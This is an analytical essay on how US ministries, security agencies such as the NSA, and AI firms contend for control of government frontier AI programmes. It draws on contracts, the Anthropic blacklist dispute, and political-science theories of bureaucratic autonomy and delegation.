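# Who controls government frontier AI programmes: ministries, security agencies and contractors

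## The actors and the means by which a programme is controlled

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private firms build most of them; in the United States, these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments want to use the models for work ranging from office paperwork to military planning and hacking foreign computer networks, and to know what an enemy could do with them. A government frontier AI programme is any organised public effort to build, buy, adapt, use or test these models.

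Ministries, security agencies and contractors take part in government frontier AI programmes. A ministry is a government department, as Americans call it, whose head answers to the president, cabinet, parliament or ruling party. One example is the US Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests frontier models and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Another is the Defense Department, or the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. A security agency is an intelligence, signals, cyber or military body that works largely in secret, usually inside or beside a ministry. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence and code-making agency, belongs to the Defense Department. A contractor is a private firm or university that a government pays to build, run or supply part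 of a programme.

The same official can hold both intelligence and civilian policy roles. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, also took on the White House's AI portfolio, which gave him a leading part in domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

### Renting a model

In a typical older weapons programme, the government commissioned the weapon, paid for its design and owned the result. By contrast, a firm usually builds a frontier model for commercial customers, keeps the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does), and sells the government permission to use it. The firm also decides when to replace the model with a newer version.

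The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, under what it called a "commercial-first approach" meant to draw on the firms' technology and talent (CDAO, 2025). The terms stayed hidden for more than a year, until a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced over 400 pages of contract papers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes deals that go well beyond a software licence. The firms agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models and to build prototypes with them. They could receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and forecast where the technology was heading, which lets them influence what the Pentagon seeks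 from its suppliers.

Not every deal amounts to renting a model. In May 2026 the Pentagon also signed a deal with Nvidia for its Nemotron models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that these models are open, so users can inspect and modify them. A ministry that holds its own copy of an open model does not depend on the maker's continued goodwill. Even with a closed model, it is unclear how much a firm can see or stop once its software runs on a classified network.

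### Building, adapting, using and testing

Much confusion about who controls "the AI" comes from running four activities together.

Building means training a new model, which takes enormous computing power and a research staff that few governments have. In the American programmes, the firms do this training.

Adapting means changing a finished model for a particular job, through further training, new standing instructions or looser rules on when it refuses requests. The Pentagon wanted looser refusal rules from OpenAI, and Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates" in one version of the contract. OpenAI says that the clause was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement leaves it out. If so, the ministry got the model, but OpenAI kept its say over how the model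 behaves. Some adaptation does go ahead. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September 2026 officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models.

The public hears most about how the programmes are used. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used the general-purpose portal GenAI.mil in its first five months, according to a Pentagon count cited in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The portal offered Google's Gemini, and added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). A contract can restrict use to some parts of a ministry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the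 NSA, would need a further modification of the contract before they could use the firm's services. The Intercept (2026) pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not released the contract, so outsiders could not tell whether the promise was binding.

In pre-release testing, a government body examines a model before the firm offers it to customers, to learn what the model can do and how it fails. This testing is voluntary in the United States. CAISI does some of it, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a testing scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as NSA-run, while DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) says only that the agency has "a key role". The NSA's deputy director would not name the participating firms. A tester may learn a great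 deal about a model without having the power to delay its release.

### Five means of control

One body can direct another through legal authority, money, information, access to the model, and expert staff.

Legal authority is the right to order, license or forbid. An agency can use it to stop a project that it does not fund. The Pentagon used this authority in March 2026 when it labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its contractors from using the firm's products. Courts can review such orders. A federal judge in California struck down one version of the designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, which rests on procurement law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

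Funding gives a government control when the recipient needs the money. A government can withhold payment, but a contractor with plenty of other work may leave. The Pentagon's award to Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million, while the firm raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about four hundred times as much. These figures suggest that the contract alone gave the Pentagon little control over the firm. The ban put more pressure on Anthropic because it also applied to other companies that work for the military. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. Public bodies are far easier to control through funding. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

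Information gives an advantage to whoever has it first or has it alone. Firms know their models best. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 the NSA was urging agencies to strengthen their encryption, partly because of discoveries that frontier AI companies had made and disclosed. Under the Pentagon's contracts, the firms also forecast the risks of their own products, which Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept is a conflict of interest. But firms can also lack information about how governments use their products. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

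Access to a model includes both the ability to run it and the power to grant or withdraw that ability. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to just over 40 organisations. The NSA had access. Two sources told Axios that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps to defend banks and power plants, did not (*Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It is not known whether Anthropic turned CISA away or CISA was slow to ask.

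A government needs expert staff to judge a model and make it work; without them, it has to trust the supplier's choices. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired that month, the next one resigned after a few months, and the post was then left to an acting head. Meanwhile, the firms lend their own experts. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, provides for company engineers who can work alongside military commands. Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the NSA to guide its use of Mythos and customise the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. Borrowed experts solve the immediate problem, but they can also deepen lock-in, a customer's dependence on a supplier it can no longer easily replace.

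### Who prevails

An organisation chart shows who has legal authority over a programme, but little about who controls it in practice. On paper the NSA answers to the Secretary of Defense. In April, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security, the NSA was using the firm's most powerful model, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). CAISI still belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials around April to help manage the centre. An organisation chart also cannot settle disagreements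 between ministries of equal rank. Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) reports that in September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by the Commerce Secretary.

A better way to tell who controls a programme is to examine each dispute between two bodies and ask which one got its way and whether the other could have reversed the decision.

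An agency that gets its way because its minister cannot stop it is in a different position from one whose minister could stop it but has chosen not to. Theories of bureaucratic autonomy depend on a similar distinction, between superiors who defer to an agency against their own preference and superiors who agree with it.

The NSA's use of Mythos shows why it can be hard to say which actor controls a programme. In April the agency had the model it wanted. In June the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic, the firm withdrew its newest models, and parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The White House could therefore cut off at least some of the NSA's access, whether or not it meant to.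 Anthropic also had some control over access, because the NSA teams that test the government's own networks had reportedly received Mythos through Project Glasswing, the firm's early-access scheme.

The public record does not settle whether the NSA defied the Pentagon. On 1 May the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, maintained that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk but called Mythos a "separate national security moment", which sounds as if the ministry was making an exception. If its leaders were content for the NSA to have the model, the episode is not evidence either way about the agency's independence from them.

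### Limits of the evidence

The first gap in the public record is budgets. The United States publishes yearly totals for intelligence spending but keeps the NSA's share secret. The $200 million attached to each AI contract is a ceiling, so it does not show how much the Pentagon spent.

Contract terms are nearly as hard to obtain. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Defense Secretary for the full text of the agreements that let eight firms onto classified networks. She said the department had told Congress almost nothing except that the deals allowed all "lawful operational use" (Warren 2026). Warren is a critic of the policy, but other evidence supports her complaint about secrecy. A Brennan Center report on military AI finds that even basic information about the systems the Pentagon is adopting is missing. In the papers that The Intercept won in court, the government blacked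 out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract.

Released documents can also mislead. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the "minimal refusal rates" clause was the signed one. Hours later, Biddle recounts, the same lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. Outsiders must now rely on the two parties who negotiated the clause for an account of its status.

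Much of the recent American evidence comes from anonymous officials, often cited two at a time, who may have a side in the dispute they describe. Accounts from named sources can also become inaccurate when repeated. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the NSA's director had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that it was a controlled security exercise on internal networks.

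The last problem is the hardest to correct for. Disputes between these bodies become visible mostly when they go badly. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued largely in public, but hardly anyone would know they had disagreed if they had quietly compromised. A firm that drops a condition because it expects a refusal leaves no trace, and neither does a minister who never asks what an agency is doing. The known cases therefore probably overstate open conflict and understate quiet deference. Older cases whose records are now open provide a partial check.

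Where no clear dispute is known, the best remaining evidence of who could have won one is who held the five means of control. Each case below ends with a short assessment of who held which.

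## Why security agencies gain independence from the ministries above them

Ministers usually have the legal authority to overrule the security agencies beneath them. An agency can therefore act independently only if it has an advantage in some other means of control, or if its minister chooses not to use that authority. Political scientists have several theories of how this happens. Most of these theories are based on American history, and often on agencies that kept few secrets, so applying them to the NSA or its counterparts abroad requires some care.

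### Reputation and allies

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2001) studied three American departments between 1860 and 1930. He calls a bureaucracy autonomous when its officials act on their own wishes, and politicians and organised interests defer to them despite preferring something else. Deference is the harder condition to meet, because an agency that does what its minister wanted all along is not autonomous, however little supervision it gets.

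Gifford Pinchot, the Agriculture Department's chief forester, wanted his bureau to take over the national forest reserves from the Interior Department. He advertised the bureau's work, convinced much of the press that nobody else understood forestry as well, and built a coalition that included ranchers, the Sierra Club and the General Federation of Women's Clubs. In 1905 Congress gave him the forests, although Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud" two years before. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that nobody had contemplated when Congress passed the law, and Congress could do little to stop him.

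In Carpenter's account, an agency's independence depends on three conditions. First, its officials must want something different from what politicians want. He thinks hiring by merit does not guarantee this, because distinct outlooks developed agency by agency, often through officials' own recruiting networks. Second, the officials need the capacity to carry out their plans, which means talented staff who work well together. Third, the agency needs a reputation for doing something nobody else in government can do, and allies outside government who are too varied for any one party or lobby to control.

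The Post Office met all three. Congress resisted its plans for new services in the early 1890s, when the department was running a large deficit. Officials reduced the deficit and won support from farmers, journalists, business interests and the moral reformers who admired the department's campaigns against pornography and lotteries. By 1913 the Post Office was running savings banks and a parcel service whose prices it set itself. When President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use its policing powers against their political opponents, its officials refused. The Agriculture Department had its scientists, as well as Pinchot and the chemist Harvey Wiley. Wiley campaigned for twenty years for a food and drug law, which passed in 1906 with the support of more than a hundred organisations.

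The Interior Department looked stronger than either, but it got its way less often than a smaller department with better staff, even though it had legal authority and money, two of the five means of control. It managed vast public lands, paid out billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, and had beneficiaries in every state. But it ran the pensions as Republicans in Congress and the main veterans' organisation wanted. When Congress gave it more than $100 million to irrigate the West, its Reclamation Service wasted the money, and Congress put every project under outside review.

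According to Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), the officials who won these fights were mostly mid-level bureau chiefs rather than department heads, and they often won even though Congress was indifferent or hostile. In an AI programme, it would be worth looking for the same pattern among officials below the minister and the agency's director.

The Post Office closed small rural post offices even where Republican appointees ran them, which Carpenter counts as a sign of its autonomy. Samuel Kernell, another political scientist, thought that Congress wanted the closures and used the Post Office to hide its own part in them, according to a summary in Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes. Carpenter replied in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*. The dispute points to a difficulty for every theory in this area, because politicians who defer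 to an agency behave much like politicians who secretly agree with it.

Carpenter left the armed forces and the State Department out of his book because he reasoned that the president's greater constitutional authority in foreign policy makes autonomy there a different matter. Applying his conditions to a security agency is therefore an extrapolation. The NSA plainly has capacity, and a good claim to skills that no ministry can match. Allies are harder to win, because a secret agency cannot campaign as Pinchot's bureau did when it mailed more than nine million circulars a year. Its likeliest allies are the military commands and ministries that read its reports, and the contractors that supply it. On Carpenter's reasoning, such a narrow circle should make an agency's independence fragile. If security agencies are nonetheless hard to control, the reason probably has to do with ministers' lack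 of information.

### What a minister does not know

A simple mathematical model shows how ignorance leads a ministry to give up control. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran built on a model of this kind in their 1999 work on when Congress delegates decisions to the executive branch.

Suppose a ministry must decide how loose to make the rules for using a new AI model, without knowing how dangerous the model is. The outcome is the policy it picks plus a shock, which stands for everything it does not know:

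outcome = policy + shock

The ministry wants an outcome of 0. A positive outcome means the rules were too loose, and a negative one means they were too tight. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and R, so a larger R means the ministry knows less about what the shock will be. The ministry's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0, so one big mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

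If the ministry decides alone, its best choice is a policy of 0, which leaves the outcome equal to the shock. Its expected loss is then the average squared shock, R²/3. Now suppose a security agency has studied the model and knows the shock exactly. The agency wants an outcome of b, its bias. If the ministry lets the agency decide, the agency sets the policy to b minus the shock, so the outcome is always b and the ministry always loses b².

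The ministry does better by delegating whenever b² is less than R²/3, or when b is below about 0.58 times R. With R = 3, the ministry expects to lose 3 if it decides alone, so it will delegate to an agency whose bias is below about 1.73. With R = 6, it expects to lose 12 and will accept a bias of up to about 3.46. If the agency's bias is 2, the ministry loses 4 by delegating, so it keeps the decision when R = 3 but delegates when R = 6. The agency is equally biased and equally skilled in both cases, and it gets to decide in the second only because the ministry knows less.

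An agency can lose that room if its ministry learns even a little. Suppose the ministry facing R = 6 hires testers who can tell it only whether the shock is positive or negative. That halves the range of possibilities, so the ministry is as uncertain as if R were 3. It is no longer better off delegating to the agency with a bias of 2, even though the agency still knows far more.

A ministry can also delegate within limits. With R = 3 and the same agency as before, suppose the ministry allows any policy up to 1 but nothing looser. Two times in three, the agency would like to go above 1 and has to stop there. The ministry's expected loss falls to about 2.2, compared with 3 if it decides alone and 4 if it gives the agency full discretion. The limit only works if the ministry would notice when the agency crossed it.

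R is fixed in the model, but an agency that works in secret can raise it by withholding information, and has a motive to do so because a more ignorant ministry will tolerate a larger bias. The model also covers only a single decision and includes no way to punish anyone. Real ministries deal with the same agency for years, so an agency that misleads its minister risks losing trust it will want later.

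### Routine inspection and outside complaints

A ministry or parliament can notice that an agency has crossed a line through what McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On patrol, legislators routinely inspect an agency's work through hearings, audits and reports, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. With fire alarms, they give citizens, firms and interest groups the means to complain, and step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress generally prefers to rely on complaints, which take less effort. If so, a shortage of hearings does not prove that Congress has given up control, and an agency that expects complaints may behave well enough to avoid them.

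In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) disagreed both with scholars who equated delegation with abdication and with those who assumed that oversight would prevent legislators from losing control. In their model, how much legislators learn depends partly on how hard it is for an outsider to alert them.

Secrecy makes it very hard for people to complain about a security agency. They have to know that it has affected them, be free to say so, and have some proof. A farmer knows when an official has refused him a loan, but people rarely know when an intelligence service has read their messages. *National Security and Double Government*, by the law professor Michael Glennon (2014), gives American examples in which each of these conditions was missing. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away journalists, lawyers and human rights advocates who challenged a surveillance law, because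 they could not show that it had harmed them. The telephone company Verizon knew that the NSA was collecting its customers' call records every day, but the order that compelled it to hand them over also forbade it to reveal the operation. Officials who knew of such programmes risked prosecution if they leaked. The Obama administration used the Espionage Act against leakers eight times in its first term, compared with three times in the previous 92 years.

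When outsiders cannot complain, oversight depends more on routine inspection, and Congress does not seem to do much of it. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, counted hearings by fifteen congressional committees in five sample years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in all but one of those years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Only two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency, while about a third or more of the members of the armed services committees have usually served in the military.

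Zegart blames incentives more than secrecy. Voters care little about intelligence, and legislators cannot claim credit with constituents for a classified satellite. Term limits also force members off the committees just as they learn the subject. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that mastering the basics took half of an eight-year term. The Senate abolished its limit in 2005. Zegart's counts are old, and they measure activity, which is only loosely related to control. She concedes that the mere threat of a hearing can deter officials, which looks from outside like no oversight.

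Her evidence also complicates Carpenter's theory. She cites a 1996 House Intelligence Committee report which found that intelligence had "no natural advocates in the public at large". Carpenter would see this as a weakness, since an agency without a public following has few people to defend it. But few people watch such an agency either, so it may not need defenders.

These studies are about Congress. A minister is in a better position, because a defence secretary can ask the NSA for almost any document, which no voter and few legislators can do. But somebody still has to tell the minister what to ask for. In other fields, newspapers, aggrieved companies and rival departments often do this, but classification limits what they can tell a minister about a security agency.

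### Agencies that began weak

Existing departments can sometimes limit the power of new security agencies. Zegart's *Flawed by Design* traces how the main American national security bodies were created in the late 1940s. President Truman wanted a system that worked, but the Navy, War, State and Justice departments wanted to protect their own intelligence staffs and had the expertise and staying power to fight for them. As a result, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lacked the statutory authority to do its assigned job. Navy opposition also crippled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of senior officers, for nearly forty years. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* similarly reports that the influence of the State and Defense departments, and the limited authority of the directors of central intelligence, kept major reform plans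 from emerging within the intelligence community.

The National Security Council is the exception in Zegart's history. It also began as a by-product of compromise, but several presidents used loopholes in the 1947 law to make its staff much stronger. So a weak body can gain independence from the big departments if the president finds it useful, though it then depends on the president instead.

This theory may fit the NSA less well. The Truman administration set up the agency in secret in 1952, and the public did not learn of it for many years (interview with Glennon, Tufts Now, 2014). Rival departments could still object privately, but Congress and the public could not shape the agency through open debate.

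### Double government

Glennon makes a much stronger claim than the others. He argues that several hundred officials at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the key decisions in American security policy. This is his explanation for why that policy changed so little from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, who had campaigned against much of it. Glennon borrows from Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer who divided Britain's institutions into "dignified" ones, such as the monarchy, which win the public's loyalty, and "efficient" ones, such as the cabinet, which govern. In American security policy, Glennon argues, the president, Congress and the courts have become the dignified part.

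In the Tufts Now interview, Glennon describes this group as having no leader and no formal structure, and he does not allege a conspiracy. Its members respond to visible incentives, and many stay on when administrations change. Robert Gates remained Defense Secretary under Obama, Robert Mueller remained director of the FBI, and John Brennan, who had been chief of staff to the CIA's director under Bush, later ran the CIA himself. Glennon quotes a former CIA lawyer as saying that the new administration changed "virtually nothing" in the agency's existing programmes, apart from the interrogation programme.

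But continuity is also what one would expect if Obama, once in office, agreed with his agencies. Candidates can denounce a surveillance programme without risk, whereas a president who shuts it down will be blamed for the next attack. Some of Glennon's own facts fit this explanation better than his. Obama did end the use of torture, which suggests that he could change a policy when he wanted to. He also ordered six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush had, and a president merely going along with an inherited programme would hardly have needed to expand it so much. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* finds the theory only partly correct and points out that the White House had led recent policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba.

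A defender of Glennon could reply that presidents learn about threats mainly from the agencies, so the agencies may have produced the presidents' agreement. That is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test. Cases where a president did not know what an agency was doing would be better evidence. Glennon cites one, a 2013 Washington Post report in which officials said that Obama had not known until that summer about American surveillance of allied leaders, but the officials had an obvious reason to protect the president from embarrassment. Overall, Glennon's argument is more convincing about Congress and the courts than about the White House.

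Open quarrels between security agencies and the officials above them make the agencies' independence easier to study, because they show that the two sides want different things. In the Cato Institute's *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony*, Glennon says that the appearance of harmony between elected officials and the security bureaucracy collapsed in the Trump years.

### Catching and punishing

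The political scientist Peter Feaver accounts for punishment, which the delegation model leaves out. In *Armed Servants* he treats the civilian leadership as a principal and the armed forces as its agent. The agent can "work", doing what the civilians want, or "shirk", which here means pursuing its own preferences. Whether it obeys depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish them for shirking.

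Suppose an agency values getting its own way at 10 and would lose 40 if its minister punished it (the numbers are invented). It will obey only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in four. Secrecy lowers the chance that the minister finds out. Being hard to replace lowers the chance that the minister acts, since punishing the only people who can do a job also hurts whoever needs the job done. The unique reputation that Carpenter describes also protects an agency, because it makes punishing the agency more harmful to the minister.

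Civilians also have to decide how closely to monitor the armed forces. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises Feaver's argument that the more burdensome monitoring is for civilians, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Feaver was answering Samuel Huntington, who had argued that civilians control the armed forces best by leaving professional officers alone in military matters. Feaver replied that American civilians had not done this during the Cold War, by many of Huntington's own measures, yet had still kept control.

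It is hard to tell why a security agency goes unpunished. The agency may be obeying its minister, the minister may not know what it does, or the minister may know and think a fight is not worth it. A sacking or a budget cut after clear disobedience would be far more informative, but such events seldom become public.

### Predictions for AI programmes

If Carpenter is right, independence will go to an agency that convinces others that it alone can judge or use frontier models. The NSA already leads in skill and reputation, while CISA, the civilian cyber agency, has lost too many staff to expect much deference. But renting models from firms weakens any agency's claim to be unique, because a ministry that can buy the same model has less reason to defer, unless the agency also has data or specialists that the ministry cannot get. AI firms could also become the outside allies that secret agencies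 usually lack.

The delegation model implies that an agency gains more discretion when the technology changes faster. Each new AI system has abilities that the ministry does not yet understand, which raises R again. The delegation model also implies that ministries with their own testers will keep more decisions for themselves. The Commerce Department has CAISI to do this testing. If CAISI's small budget is too small for the work, the delegation model implies that judgement will pass to whoever knows more, either the firm that built the system or the NSA, which has a part in testing.

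Commercial models may also bring back some of the outside complaints that secrecy usually prevents. Their makers have lawyers, investors and employees who can object in public, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon blacklisted it. Disputes over rented models should therefore become public more often than disputes over models that an agency has adapted and runs on its own classified network. A lack of public disputes over these agency-run models is weak evidence that everyone agrees.

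Zegart's history suggests that new AI offices will start out weak wherever older departments help to write their powers, and will grow mainly if a president backs them. Glennon's thesis implies that AI policy in the security agencies should change little when a new president takes office, even one who campaigned against it. In one early case, however, the White House's export controls on Anthropic reportedly led parts of the NSA to lose access to the firm's newest model, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of his thesis, that the president has only nominal control.

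Under Feaver's model, AI could either reduce or increase an agency's independence. Software can record every request, so a ministry that insisted on seeing those records could monitor an agency's use of AI more easily than it monitors most secret work. But an agency that controlled the records could withhold them. The ministry's threats to punish the agency would also become less credible as military operations came to depend on the agency's tools.

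If a ministry hired good testers of its own, the result would help show whether an agency's independence depends more on the ministry's ignorance or on the agency's reputation. In the delegation model, the ministry would take decisions back as soon as it knew enough to make them itself. In Carpenter's account, the change would be slower, because politicians would keep deferring to the agency until the new testers had earned a reputation and allies.

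## Why governments keep or lose control of the firms they hire

A president can dismiss the director of the NSA, but nobody in government can dismiss the head of Google or OpenAI, and either firm can turn down public work. A government therefore controls its contractors mostly by bargaining, and its success depends on how much it knows and how easily it could manage without them.

### Governments with goals of their own

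Control only matters if the government wants something that its contractors do not. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued in *Bringing the State Back In* (1985) that states can form and pursue goals that do not simply reflect the demands of social groups or classes. American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s had mostly treated government as an arena in which interest groups competed. Skocpol's idea, a state's autonomy from the private interests around it, differs from Carpenter's bureaucratic autonomy, which concerns a single agency's relationship with the politicians above it.

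Eric Nordlinger applied the idea to democracies in *On the Autonomy of the Democratic State* (1981). He counted officials as autonomous when they overrode the public's wishes, persuaded the public to change its mind, or acted on a preference the public already shared. The last category is broad enough to include a defence ministry that agreed with its AI supplier and had never refused it anything.

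Stephen Krasner's history of American policy on foreign raw materials, which Skocpol reviews, offers a harder test because strategic aims often conflicted with the interests of powerful companies. Krasner found that policy was most likely to depart from corporate demands when military intervention abroad or America's role in the world was at stake. He credited the White House and the State Department, which he thought were better insulated from lobbying than the rest of the government. Skocpol was not fully convinced, because both bodies might have served business as a class while refusing particular companies. The same doubt applies to AI, because a government that bans one supplier and signs with its competitors has defied one firm but may still be doing what the industry wants.

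Skocpol expects independent action mainly from career officials who work as a coherent group and have few ties to the dominant economic interests. These officials also need skilled staff, for whom governments compete with private employers. She thinks that if a country's best graduates did not already prefer public careers by the start of the industrial era, it is difficult to create that preference later. Frontier AI is an extreme case because most people who have trained a leading model work for a firm.

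### Close enough to learn, independent enough to refuse

Officials who keep their distance from an industry learn little about it. In *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans (1995) studied how Brazil, India and Korea tried to build computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. He focused on the kind of state involvement because he thought arguing about the amount was unproductive. The most successful kind, which he called "embedded autonomy", combined a coherent civil service with close links to business. *The Always Embedded State* (2018) explains that the civil service allowed a government to form a consistent industrial policy without preying on the economy, and the links gave ministries and major industrialists a regular way to negotiate goals. Evans places Brazil and India between Korea, the successful case, and its opposite, Zaire, whose government took wealth and gave nothing of value back.

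Officials need links to industry to make informed policy, and they need independence to avoid ending up working for it. Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA provide a link, but the arrangement fits Evans's description only if the agency has its own staff who can tell when the engineers' advice mainly suits Anthropic.

Ellen Kay Trimberger, another scholar whose work Skocpol summarises, set a stricter standard. She called officials relatively autonomous only if they neither came from the dominant economic classes nor formed close personal and economic ties with them once in office. But Trimberger was explaining how officials in Meiji Japan and Atatürk's Turkey destroyed an existing upper class, and a government doing that has little need for that class's advice. A ministry that rents a model needs the supplier to stay in business and explain the product, so Evans's account fits this case better.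 Trimberger's condition about ties formed in office still matters, because officials may go easy on a firm they hope to join.

Evans's theory applies less well to frontier AI firms. He studied governments that wanted to create local computer firms, and such firms have strong reasons to listen to the government. Frontier AI firms already have customers and investors, so they have less reason to listen.

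The United States has long had links of this kind, although its politicians seldom call them industrial policy. *America Inc.?* (Weiss, 2014) attributes the country's record of innovation to a "national security state" of agencies and programmes devoted to military preparedness and technological supremacy. Weiss includes the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and civilian bodies such as the National Institutes of Health. Kelton's (2016) review of the book explains that American hostility to big government pushed these agencies towards hybrid public-private ventures, which extended the state's reach. Weiss calls this relationship "governed interdependence".

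IBM built up its skill in computers while working on SAGE, a military early-warning system, and the software behind Google Earth grew out of research backed by In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm funded mostly by the CIA. Roland's review of *America Inc.?* gives both examples and also describes what Weiss calls "spin-around", in which an agency helps create a commercial product so that it can later buy the product cheaply off the shelf.

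These cases are good evidence that security agencies helped create whole industries, but weaker evidence about who has control once an industry is established. IBM learned from a military contract, whereas the agencies now renting frontier models began doing so after private investors had paid for most of the development. Spin-around also makes the agency one customer among many, which lowers the price but gives the agency less say over the product. According to Kelton, Weiss herself expected problems because of financial pressures, production moving overseas and deadlock in Congress.

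### The trade-off between competence and control

A government that cannot do a job itself has to work through somebody else. *The Governor's Dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) calls the government the governor and the body it works through the intermediary. A very competent intermediary is hard to command, because the governor would lose so much if the intermediary walked away. The governor can impose detailed rules, approvals and inspections, but these restrict the skills for which it chose the intermediary. Many intermediaries also have skills and standing that no governor gave them, whereas the usual account of principals and agents assumes that the principal grants the agent its authority and can take it back. The problem also arises with public bodies, to which *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, 2024) applies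 the same theory.

Suppose a ministry has 100 tasks for an AI system each year (the numbers are invented). A leading commercial model could do 90 of them, but the firm's usage policy forbids 10, which leaves 80. The ministry's own weaker model can do 60, and no outsider can forbid any of them.

The ministry would choose the commercial model, despite its restrictions, if it were certain to stay available. But the firm might withdraw it, or another part of the government might cut off access. Let w be the chance of this happening in a given year, and suppose that an unprepared ministry would then complete no tasks that year. On average, it will complete 80 × (1 − w) tasks a year, which is more than 60 if w is below 25%.

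The ministry could instead rent the commercial model and maintain its own as a reserve, which would take the equivalent of five tasks a year. It would then expect to complete 80 × (1 − w) + 60 × w − 5 = 75 − 20w tasks. Or it could demand a permanent copy to run on its own machines, free of the usage policy. If the firm will hand over only an older version that can do 70 tasks, when the newest can do 90, the ministry gives up 20 tasks in exchange for control.

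| Tasks completed on average | w = 5% | w = 15% | w = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest commercial model only | 76 | 68 | 56 |
| Commercial model with in-house reserve | 74 | 72 | 69 |
| Older copy under the ministry's control | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| In-house model only | 60 | 60 | 60 |

When the risk is small, the ministry should rent the newest model and accept the firm's terms. Above a risk of about 8%, a reserve is worth having, and above 25% the older copy is best. The in-house model is never the best option on its own, but it improves the ministry's bargaining position. If the firm withdraws, a ministry with a reserve loses only 20 tasks instead of 80, so it can refuse many more of the firm's demands.

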